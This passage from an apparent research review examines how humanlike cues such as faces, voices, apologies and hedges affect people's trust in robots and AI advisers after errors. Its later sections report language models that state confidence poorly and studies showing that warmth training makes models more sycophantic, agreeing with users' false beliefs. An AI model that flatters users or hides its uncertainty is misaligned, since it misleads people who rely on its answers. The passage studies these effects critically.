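| What people do with a humanlike aid | Trust before errors, compared with a plain aid | Fall in trust after errors |
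|---|---|---|
| Expect it to make mistakes as a person would | Lower | Smaller |
| Expect humanlike abilities from it | Higher | Larger |
| Feel betrayed when it fails | Higher if its warmth wins them over, lower if they fear betrayal | Probably larger |

### Advice that gradually gets worse

In the three experiments by de Visser and colleagues, participants took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less in the more humanlike agents. Cohen and colleagues, describing these results, add that people initially had more trust in the agents that did not look humanlike. Both findings match the first row of the table. But trust that starts lower can fall less for that reason alone, as in the example of the 95% and 80% expectations, so the two findings together are weaker evidence of forgiveness than the word "resilience" suggests.

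The smaller fall could also mean that trust has become less sensitive to reliability. If trust in the computer falls from 80 to 30 while trust in the avatar falls from 70 to 40, the avatar loses 20 points less, but people have also distinguished less sharply between its good and bad advice. Improving the advice again at the end would help to separate forgiveness from insensitivity. A forgiving user's trust should recover quickly, whereas the trust of a user who pays little attention to accuracy would hardly fall or recover.

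The humanlike agents' advantage was larger when participants faced more uncertainty. This makes sense because people who can't easily tell whether advice is wrong have to rely on what they expected of the adviser. It is also concerning, because it implies that a humanlike manner protects trust most when people are least able to catch mistakes.

The advice always went from good to bad, so its reliability fell as participants spent longer on the task. Later studies of robots show that people's judgments can also change considerably over a session for other reasons. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people rated a bathing-assistance robot three times. Their ratings of its reliability and technical competence fell after it began to make mistakes, then rose almost to where they had started, although the mistakes continued. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that people may have found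 these errors less severe than those of a feeding robot in the same study. If the study had tested only the bathing robot, and that robot had been humanlike, the recovery could easily have been mistaken for evidence that humanlike design makes trust more resilient.

De Visser and colleagues included a plain computer for comparison, but time may affect trust in each agent differently. For example, an avatar may be more entertaining than a computer for the first few minutes, and trust in it might then drop as the novelty fades. That drop would hide some of the trust's resilience to errors.

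### A replication with foreign words

In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tried to replicate the 2016 result with agents that help people learn vocabulary. Each of the 60 participants worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. For each of 96 foreign words, participants guessed the meaning alone, received an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. The agents' recommendations were right 100% of the time at first, then 67.5%, then 50% and finally 0%. The experiment also varied whether participants watched a video introducing the agents.

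Hapsari and colleagues found that trust declined differently with different agents, but they found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. These differences would support the theory that humanlike aids keep trust longer after errors only if trust fell less as the agents became more humanlike.

Every participant used all four agents, which removes differences in how trusting people are in general and makes the test more sensitive than its sample size suggests. With 60 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two agents of about 0.36 standard deviations (of each person's difference between the agents), which is respectable for trust ratings.

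The experiment is less informative about behaviour. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each participant saw only six words for each agent at each level of reliability. Someone who accepted the advice on three of six words could easily have accepted it on two or four. By a rough calculation, this noise alone could have hidden a difference of ten to fifteen percentage points between two agents in how far reliance fell. After seeing one agent become less reliable, participants may also have expected the next to do the same, which would make the agents look more alike.

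In the last stage of the experiment, the agent was right 0% of the time, so learners choosing among several meanings made a mistake whenever they accepted its recommendation. If a friendly face had made their trust more resilient at that point, it would have harmed them.

### Industrial robots called Tom and Paul

Roesler and Onnasch tested their predictions about error types with a robot arm that handed people boxes of LEGO bricks to assemble into mock circuit boards. For half of the 44 people in the analysis, the robot was presented as a colleague named Tom, with moving eyes on a screen. For the others, it was presented as a tool, and the screen showed the manufacturer's logo. The robot appeared to check the bricks before handing them over. The first eight boxes were faultless, but two of the next eight contained a brick of the wrong colour. The wrong brick was either light grey instead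 of dark grey, an understandable mistake, or pink.

Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 74 before the task to 80 after the faultless boxes, then fell to 73 after the errors. Neither the robot's design nor the type of error had a detectable effect on this fall. But people rated the humanlike Tom as less reliable overall than the plain robot, 74% against 83%, although both made the same mistakes. Roesler and Onnasch had expected the humanlike design to raise trust.

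They also timed how long people took to assemble and check each board, assuming that people who trusted the robot would check less. The average time fell from 17.7 seconds at the start to 12.7 after the faultless boxes, and then to 12.1 after the errors. It seems much more likely that people had become quicker at assembling LEGO than that they trusted the robot at least as much after it had handed them wrong bricks.

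*Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023) was a follow-up with a different robot and 51 people. It varied only the robot's written description, which presented it as either a colleague called Paul or a tool called PR-5. The robot guided people through the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. After three faultless puzzles, it gave one wrong instruction. Participants had to press an emergency button so that everyone would notice the error.

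Trust fell from 85 to 64 and perceived reliability from 94 to 66, with no significant difference by whether the robot was called Paul or PR-5. The experiment was smaller than Roesler had planned. Judging from the published statistics, the name and description could have made the fall in trust about 13 points larger or smaller without the difference being significant. The experiment therefore rules out that calling a robot Paul prevents the loss of trust entirely, but not that it makes the loss substantially smaller.

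Whether participants' trust fell too far depends on what they thought they were rating. Solving a four-disk puzzle takes 15 moves, so the robot had given at least 45 correct instructions before its single error, a record of about 98%. If participants were rating individual instructions, a perceived reliability of 66% seems far too low. But they may have been counting whole puzzles, and three successes and one failure make 75%, which is much closer to their ratings.

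People did not find the humanlike robot significantly more humanlike than the plain one in either experiment. Those who think humanlike cues make trust more resilient could therefore reply that the cues were too weak to change what people expected. *The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* (2024) reports a virtual-reality experiment that partly answers this objection. People did rate a robot with a humanlike communication style as significantly more humanlike than one with a machinelike style, but the style had no significant effect on how their trust developed before a violation, after it and at the end.

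A humanlike cue that works at first may have less effect over time. Cohen and colleagues had 22 pairs of people direct a simulated drone with a "synthetic" pilot, actually an experimenter typing in restricted language. The pairs completed ten 40-minute missions, with failures from the second mission on. The researchers counted how often people used language that treated the pilot as a person, such as "please" or "he", and as an object, such as "it". Language treating the pilot as a person was less common in the eighth and ninth missions than in the second, and language treating it as an object was more common. Cohen and colleagues suggest that failures made the pilot seem more like a tool.

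If that is right, errors gradually remove the impression of humanness that is supposed to keep people trusting the aid after it makes mistakes. The evidence is only suggestive, because the overall tests for change across missions were not significant, and people may instead stop saying "please" because they are busy or used to the task.

### An expressive robot that breaks social rules

Ayaz and colleagues tested a richer set of cues. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. For half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. For the others, it stayed motionless and silent between its lines. An operator secretly controlled both versions from a script.

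Each participant had three sessions with the robot Pepper. In each session they chatted about subjects such as travel or music, then chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island. Pepper argued for an item they had not chosen. They also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could then revise their ranking. In the first two sessions Pepper stayed on topic and gave sensible reasons. In the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices illogically.

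These errors reduced trust in both versions of the robot. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that a score for the robot's influence on people's decisions fell 60%, from 0.25 to 0.10. Eye contact and nodding evidently did not compensate for poor performance, although *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports that such behaviour does.

It is less certain whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust declined faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. But the researchers surveyed trust only once per session, and only one session contained errors, so they could hardly have measured how fast it fell. In their article, Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged trust in the robot and its influence whether or not it was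 expressive, but that people's brain responses to the errors differed.

The case for an extra penalty rests mainly on that difference. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one that responds to broken expectations and one that people use to infer what others intend, and the two regions became more closely coordinated. Closer coordination predicted higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence on people's choices. The researchers found this chain only with the expressive robot, and interpret it to mean that people treated its errors as social violations and the motionless robot's errors as technical faults. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) conclude in their journal article, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, that expressiveness can make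 errors disproportionately damaging to trust.

This pattern fits the betrayal argument, but a chain of correlations doesn't show that people lost more trust on average. Trust could fall by 20 points in both groups even if it correlated closely with oxytocin in one and not at all in the other. The comparison of correlations is also fragile. With one value from each of about 25 people per group, correlations of 0.5 and 0.1 would not differ significantly, although only the first would be significant on its own. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory.

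The fall in influence may not reflect a loss of trust. Pepper gave illogical reasons for its choices in the third session, and a person who judged each argument on its merits would have rejected more of them without changing their opinion of the robot. A few sensible recommendations after the errors would have shown whether people had stopped listening to Pepper or were only rejecting bad arguments.

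As in 2016, the errors came last. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses with a varied order gave small but consistent support for their findings. Order can matter, however. Topoglu's (2026) dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, describes a separate experiment in which people worked with robots over four consecutive days. Those who met the faulty robot first reported more rapport when they switched to the reliable one.

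All the participants were men, and the paintings had no objectively right ranking. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people react to a rude and illogical conversation partner than about how they treat a polite chatbot that gives the wrong date. Even so, it makes the general claim that social cues protect trust hard to defend.

### Apologies and other repairs

In the 2016 experiments, humanlike repair behaviour, such as apologising after a mistake, largely erased the differences between the agents. Cohen and colleagues take this to mean that how an agent communicates may affect trust more than how it looks. If so, designers do not need to give a plain computer a face for people to keep trusting it after an error.

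Other evidence for apologies is limited. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84% of participants said that their trust increased when a robot acknowledged its errors and apologised. Everyone in the study experienced the robot's errors, and about the same share considered robots more reliable after the session than before it. But the baseline was what people had expected before they met the robot, rather than a robot that made the same errors and said nothing, so some may have found it better than they had feared. Participants also said that they forgive mistakes more readily from familiar human sources than from robots. This supports one premise of the resilience argument, but only as people's opinion of themselves.

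An earlier study of a humanoid assistant called BERT2 had similarly favourable results. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016), written by the researcher who ran the study, reports that expressive and communicative behaviour was likely to make people trust a robot more even if it made mistakes. It also reports that some users might lie to the robot to avoid hurting its feelings, so researchers should be careful about asking people for their opinion of an apologetic robot in its presence.

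An aid can also try to repair trust by giving an explanation, which need not involve any show of feeling. Some participants in the virtual-reality experiment received one, but it had no significant effect on trust. Ayaz and colleagues plan to test whether acknowledging an error, apologising or signalling good intentions restores trust in a robot like Pepper.

A person who apologizes usually makes some promise to do better, and loses credibility by breaking it. An aid's scripted apology carries no such promise unless someone also corrects the fault. If the aid remains just as likely to err, an apology that restores trust only undoes what the user learned from the error.

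### When a slower loss of trust helps

Two users might both expect an aid to be right 90% of the time, the first as firmly as if they had seen 18 right answers and two wrong ones, the second as if they had seen nine right and one wrong. If the aid then makes five errors in ten trials, the first user's estimate falls to (18 + 5)/30, or about 77%, and the second's to (9 + 5)/20, or 70%. A humanlike cue that made people hold on to their first impression more firmly would make the second user respond like the first. An apology could have a similar effect. If it led the second user to excuse two of the five errors and leave them out of the count, their estimate would be 14/18, or about 78%.

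The user whose trust falls more slowly is closer to the truth if the errors were bad luck and the aid is still right 90% of the time, but the user whose trust falls faster is closer if the aid has deteriorated and is now right only half the time. Bad luck is unlikely here, because a 90% reliable aid makes five or more errors in ten trials only about once in 600 attempts. Even someone who initially saw only a 1% chance that the aid had dropped to 50% should raise that estimate to about 63% after exactly five errors. Two errors in ten would be much weaker evidence of deterioration, since a 90% reliable aid makes at least that many about a quarter of the time, and a user who kept trusting the aid after them would usually be right.

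The difference between 77% and 70% matters only if it changes what people do. Suppose both users are right 75% of the time on their own and follow the aid whenever they think it is more accurate than they are. The slower user, at 77%, will keep following it, and the quicker one, at 70%, will stop. If the aid is now right half the time, the slower user gets, on average, one fewer answer right in every four decisions. But as long as they find out which answers were wrong, their estimate will on average drop to 75% after two more trials, so the delay causes few extra errors.

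A much firmer first impression would do more harm. If it counted as much as 100 past cases, a user would still estimate the aid's reliability at 86% after the five errors. That estimate would take about 50 more trials to fall to 75%, and the user would lose about 12 correct answers in the meantime. No experiment has shown that a face or a friendly manner makes people nearly that slow to change their estimates.

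The user who gives up on the aid sooner runs a different risk. If the aid is still 90% reliable, they will get 15 fewer answers right in every hundred decisions without it. They will return to it after about seven more trials if they continue to see its advice and how it turned out. But if they stop using it altogether, like the driver who ignores a navigation system after one closed road, they will never find out that they were mistaken. In that situation, a cue that persuaded people to try the aid again could be useful, provided that they kept checking its answers for a while.

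## When a humanlike cue carries information about errors

A chatbot's smiling face looks the same whether its advice is right or wrong. A hesitant voice can be more useful if the aid sounds hesitant mainly when it is likely to be mistaken. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts whether the advice is correct. The faces, names and friendly manners in most of the experiments so far had no cue validity, so even people who paid close attention to them could not have used them to tell which advice to reject.

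### Informative and uninformative cues

Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and sounds hesitant on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Of every 100 answers, 20 sound hesitant, and 12 of those are wrong. The other 80 sound firm, and only 8 of those are wrong. A user who is right 70% of the time without the aid should follow its firm answers and use their own judgment when it sounds hesitant. If the user's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, this gives 86% accuracy, compared with 80% for always following the aid. If the same number of answers sounded hesitant at random, a fifth of both the hesitant and the firm answers would be wrong, so hesitation would not help the user decide which answers to follow.

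D-prime measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and it can also measure the validity of a cue. Someone who accepted all the firm answers and no others would accept 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, for a d-prime of about 1.53. A smile that never changes has a d-prime of zero because it accompanies right and wrong advice alike.

A cue can also differ between aids while staying the same across one aid's answers. If friendly chatbots were generally less accurate than curt ones, friendliness could help people choose between chatbots, but it couldn't help them tell which of the chosen chatbot's answers were wrong.

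Even a valid cue helps only people who interpret it correctly and have a better option than following the advice. A voter who hears doubt in a chatbot's answer about a deadline can check the county's website. Someone who has no other source and knows nothing about the subject can do little with the warning.

### Three voices for a ship classifier

Carter and colleagues compared valid humanlike cues with invalid ones in a simulation of a submarine periscope. They recruited 98 students in Western Australia and analysed data from 93, after excluding three who failed attention checks and two who took more than two hours. Each student judged whether each of 96 ships was a warship or a merchant vessel and which of eight directions it was heading in. An aid called SAM announced its answer to both parts in a man's voice. Students could accept the whole answer or reject it and enter their own, and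 they immediately learned whether they were right.

SAM was right about half of the ships. On each of the others, it got either the type of ship or the heading wrong. SAM appeared to some students as a humanoid robot. In an online survey, 50 raters had preferred the robot's picture to nine others for looking competent and trustworthy. Other students saw only a camera lens, inspired by the computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

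The researchers also gave SAM one of three voices. The first was monotone. The second had humanlike inflections that carried no information. It fell, as in a statement, on one part of the answer, chosen at random, and rose, as in a question, on the other. The third used the same inflections but fell on every correct part of an answer and rose on any part that was wrong.

| | Monotone | Random inflection | Meaningful inflection |
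|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Confidence in accepted advice (1–7) | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 |
| Trust rating | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Perceived humanlikeness | 0.93 | 1.65 | 2.02 |

Someone with no general leaning towards accepting or rejecting answers would accept about 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones at a d-prime of 4.54, and about 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones at a d-prime of 2.1.

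SAM's appearance made no detectable difference. Discrimination was 3.06 with the humanoid robot and 2.87 with the camera lens, and the average trust rating was 4.93 with both. The researchers calculated that the data were about four times as likely if appearance had no effect as if it had one.

There was decisive evidence that the voice with meaningful inflections did better than both other voices on discrimination and on confidence in accepted advice. On the trust questionnaire, it scored clearly higher than the monotone voice, but there was hardly any evidence that it scored higher than the random one. In their summary of the experiment, Carter and colleagues nevertheless report decisive evidence that it did better than both on all the trust measures.

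### Trust as the ability to predict errors

Carter and colleagues designed the experiment to test their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. According to this model, people constantly predict how an aid will perform and compare their predictions with what happens. Correct predictions make them more confident in their next ones, and surprises make them less confident. In this model, trust is a person's confidence that they can predict the aid's errors.

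The theory implies that reliability matters only because it indicates how likely an error is. Each failure will surprise someone who knows only that an aid is right 95% of the time, and they will lose trust easily. If they know that it fails in fog, they will expect those failures and can keep trusting it in clear weather. A face may raise expectations at first, but experience should soon correct them. A humanlike cue will improve people's use of an aid only if it helps them predict failures.

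The theory that trust is the ability to anticipate errors offers an attractive explanation of why faces and names have had such small effects on behaviour, but it is partly true by definition, since any cue that reveals errors must then increase trust. Trust ratings are a more independent test, and they give the theory mixed support. Across all participants, those who discriminated better also gave higher trust ratings (a correlation of 0.36), but the correlation was zero among those who heard random inflections.

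Because SAM was right half the time for every participant, the experiment can't show that predictability matters more than reliability for good calibration, although Carter and colleagues also take their results to support that idea.

The theory also predicts that people will improve with practice only if the aid gives them useful information. In the first 16 trials, average d-prime was 3.16 with the meaningful voice, 1.63 with the monotone voice and 1.59 with the random one. In the last 16, it was 3.85, 2.13 and 1.70. Carter and colleagues count these results as support because they found strong evidence of improvement only with the meaningful voice. But that group's gain (0.69) was not much larger than the monotone group's (0.50), and the overall analysis favoured a model in which the voice had no effect on how much people improved.

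The scores for these blocks are also hard to reconcile with the overall averages. If 4.54 is the average of six blocks, and the first and last were 3.16 and 3.85, the four in between must have averaged about 5.1, which would mean that people got much better and then much worse. More likely, the researchers calculated the two kinds of score differently. The contrast between the groups is therefore safer to rely on than any single score. That contrast is large in both sets of figures and was already about 1.5 units in the first block.

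### Other explanations for the better discrimination

The meaningful inflections marked all the wrong answers and only those, so a student who ignored the ships and accepted every answer without a rising inflection would never have accepted a wrong one. No real aid has such a voice, because a system that could identify all its wrong answers would withhold them. The result is better understood as an upper limit on how much a vocal cue can help than as an estimate of how much a hesitant voice would help in practice.

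The researchers also told only this group what the inflections meant, and had them practise until they could tell the two apart. The group therefore differed from the others in its training as well as in the voice it heard. Everyone received feedback after every ship, so the researchers could easily have tested whether people could learn what the inflections meant without an explanation.

Also, no group received the same information from a non-human signal. A red question mark beside the doubtful part of the answer might have worked just as well, since the theory predicts that people benefit from information about errors in any medium. Carter and colleagues also suggest that humanlike cues convey such information in a particularly natural and intuitive way, but they couldn't test this without a non-human signal to compare with the voice. They mention an earlier driving experiment in which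 a shrugging cartoon figure, shown when a semi-automated car was uncertain, improved drivers' trust and the speed of their responses. That experiment compared the figure only with no symbol, so it doesn't show whether a non-human symbol would have worked as well.

The other two groups could still get information about errors from a non-human source, the weather. SAM was right about every ship in clear conditions, half of those in haze and none of those in fog, and the researchers told everyone that it performed worse in haze and worse still in fog. A student who accepted every answer in clear weather, rejected every answer in fog and tossed a coin in haze would have accepted 40 of the 48 right answers and 8 of the 48 wrong ones. That gives a d-prime of 1.93, close to the 2.06 and 2.16 that the monotone and random groups achieved, so most of their discrimination could have come from the weather.

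The published figures imply that weather and distance together predicted every error SAM made. SAM was right about two thirds of the near ships and one third of the far ones. Given the figures for weather, this is possible only if it was right about every near ship in haze and wrong about every far ship in haze. Students could therefore, in principle, have worked out when SAM was wrong without the meaningful voice, although the voice also indicated which part of the answer was wrong. The voice's main advantage was that it was much easier to use than a rule with two conditions, which students would have had to discover during the task.

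The finding about SAM's appearance is weaker than the one about its voice, because students in the main experiment did not rate the humanoid robot as more humanlike than the camera lens (1.46 against 1.56). Carter and colleagues then showed both pictures to 17 other people, who rated the robot as much more humanlike. The researchers conclude that people need a comparison to use the rating scale properly. They may be right, but the students had no comparison, and the robot may still have made little impression on them.

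Random inflection is a better test of a humanlike cue without validity. Students found it more humanlike than the monotone voice, yet they discriminated almost equally well with both. With only about 31 people per voice, a difference of half a unit of d-prime could have gone undetected, but even that would be far smaller than the effect of the meaningful voice.

### Confidence in plain text

Plain text can also signal an aid's confidence. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering, people saw advice from a simulated AI system, along with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answers. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles.

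On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only two points. People were more likely to give up a correct answer when the system's wrong advice was labelled high confidence, and much more likely to keep a wrong answer when its correct advice was labelled low confidence.

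People evidently don't need a human voice to respond to information about an aid's confidence. They also responded to it when they should not have. With eight helpful labels and seven misleading ones, the labels had almost no validity over the whole session. Nobody had told the participants this, though, and they had little reason to suspect it. (Everyone also received the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the 18-point difference may be due to the puzzles themselves.)

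### How well language models' hedges track accuracy

A language model can express doubt with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "it's probably". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on a model's answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began with "I would say it's" and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". Such phrases would be very useful for deciding when to rely on an answer if models used them accurately.

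Models have often expressed confidence badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier work in which models hedged little, and a 2023 study in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Stated confidence that is always near 94% doesn't help users tell good explanations from bad ones.

Part of the problem is that some information about errors exists inside the model but does not reach the user. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four indications of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probability that the model internally assigned to its answer was the best calibrated, followed by how often it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The model's hedges came third, and the percentages it stated outright came last.

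Users also interpret hedges differently. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten speakers of each language to give a range for how confident the AI seemed in various answers. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than the others, while Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones. With so few people per language, the differences between languages are tentative. But a developer who adjusts a model's hedges for English speakers can't assume that a translation will have the same effect.

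### What people infer from a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about errors is lost between the model and the user. They showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75–78% of the time.

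In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence and varied in length. People believed the confident explanations more. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the questions became no more accurate, because most people knew little about the subjects and had nothing better than the model to rely on. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

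The quality of the models' internal confidence also limits what honest hedging can achieve. Even if a model put its confidence into words perfectly, and people understood it perfectly, they would still rate a wrong answer above a right one about a quarter of the time. SAM's voice, by comparison, was never wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's hedges to match an estimate of its confidence, and reports better results than instructing the model to hedge well. It acknowledges that the rewritten hedges can be no better than that estimate. Newer models may have better internal estimates than the ones Steyvers and colleagues tested, which would raise the limit.

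### Hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that suggests hedges without validity can still be useful. The researchers asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no indication of whether an answer was wrong.

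The last two columns of the table are estimates, calculated from the first two by assuming that exactly half of the AI's answers were right.

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 95% | 67% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 98% | 52% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96% | 60% |
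| Never saw the AI's answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 34% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by six points and raised accuracy by nine. Accuracy rose because people rejected more of the wrong answers while still accepting nearly all the right ones, even though the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

Doubt probably prompted people to check. People shown first-person hedges said they had searched the internet on 34% of the questions where the AI hedged and 23% of those where it didn't. Several wrote that they had followed the AI's links, or run their own search, because it seemed unsure. The students with SAM could not look anything up, which may be why random inflections did not help them. A cue without validity can therefore help when it leads people to other information, though here it mostly undid harm from the AI's answers, since people who never saw those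 answers did at least as well as those who saw the AI hedge.

The first-person and impersonal groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, although Kim and colleagues emphasise that only the first-person hedges had significant effects on these measures. Within the groups, impersonal hedges had the larger effect on agreement, lowering it by 14 points for the hedged answer, compared with six for first-person hedges. The groups differed most clearly in people's willingness to use the system again, which first-person hedges reduced.

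There is little evidence that first-person hedges worked by making the AI seem more human. People rated it about equally humanlike whether it used either kind of hedge or none. In the earlier experiment by Cohn and colleagues, the word "I" had no general effect without an expression of doubt. The content of the phrase seems to have mattered more than how human it sounded.

Warnings may vary so much in effect because only some of them show which answers are likely to be wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people respond to plausible but false answers, which can be as fluent and confident as correct ones. Cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies tend to make people rely less on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. General notices that a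 chatbot can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. Such a notice appears with every answer, so, like a humanlike face, it can't show which ones to check.

### Warmth as a sign of worse advice

A warm manner is not a valid cue to reliability if it leaves the answers unchanged, but training a language model to be warm may change them. People often soften unwelcome truths to protect a relationship, and a model that learns to imitate warm human language may learn this habit too.

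Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on four sets of questions.

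| Task | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. After adjusting for task and model, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France. Agreeing with users whether or not they are right is called sycophancy.

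The average rise in error rate was below ten points on every task, but reports of the study often give larger numbers. In a press release from their institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth made chatbots up to 30% less accurate, and the article's summary gives error rates 10 to 30 points higher. Given the averages, those figures must describe particular models and conditions.

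Ibrahim and colleagues took several steps to show that warmth caused the additional errors. Most importantly, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from three percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

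### A dispute about the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training itself, rather than the warmth, lowered the models' accuracy. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with the replies either rewritten to be warm or left in their original style. Averaged over the three models and the trivia, medical and common-falsehood questions, accuracy fell by about 5.9 points with the warm replies and 6.3 with the original ones.

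This is a serious objection, because a model trained on unaltered replies is a better baseline than one trained on cold replies. Cold replies are direct and concise, which might improve accuracy and make warmth look worse by comparison. But Shi and colleagues trained only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and used almost ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger models, and found general damage only in their smallest. Both teams could be right if heavy training on casual conversation harms small models regardless of tone, while warmth causes more of the harm in larger ones. Training a large model on warm, cold and unaltered versions of the same replies would settle the matter.

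Shi and colleagues also showed that warmth need not reduce accuracy much. When they trained models on warm replies to questions more like those in the tests, most of the losses on factual questions disappeared. The effect of instructions depended on the model and the task. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times reduced its accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%, while telling it to reserve warmth for emotional content produced its best trivia score. The always-warm instruction raised a small Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, probably because the long prompt led it to reason in more detail.

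Neither team tested the strongest models available in late 2026, and the most capable model in either study was GPT-4o, from 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare. They also note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it made the model too sycophantic, so the problem has occurred in a deployed product. It is unclear whether a friendly manner still goes with lower accuracy in current products, and the answer may differ between developers.

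Even where warmth lowers accuracy, it is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Suppose plain chatbots are wrong 15% of the time and warm ones 22.4%, which matches the average gap Ibrahim and colleagues found, and a user sees equally many answers from each. Accepting every plain chatbot's answer and rejecting every warm one's would separate right answers from wrong ones with a d-prime of only about 0.3. Rejecting a warm chatbot's answer would also usually be a mistake, since the warm chatbots are still right more than three quarters of the time.

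The lower accuracy would probably do more harm than any extra trust the warmth inspired. A user who is right 70% of the time alone, and who cannot tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, will be right 80.5% of the time if they follow a plain chatbot on 70% of questions. If the chatbot becomes warm and less accurate and the user follows it just as often, that falls to 75.3%. If the warmth leads them to follow it on 75% of questions instead, that rises slightly, to 75.7%, because even the warm chatbot is right more often than the user is alone.

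## Whether engagement and feedback help people notice errors

Users can limit the harm from an inaccurate chatbot by catching its mistakes. According to the engagement argument, humanlike design helps them do this by holding their attention, which leads them to question or check the advice. Their questions and checks would then reveal errors, and users who saw errors would rely on the chatbot less.

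The argument depends on all four steps, and some people will drop out at each one. Suppose a friendlier manner leads 10 more users in every 100 to read a wrong answer closely. Of those 10, five might question or check it, three might find the error, and one or two might then change how they use the aid. The friendlier manner would do more harm than good if it also led three other users to accept the answer because they liked the chatbot.

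### Attention to the face and attention to the text

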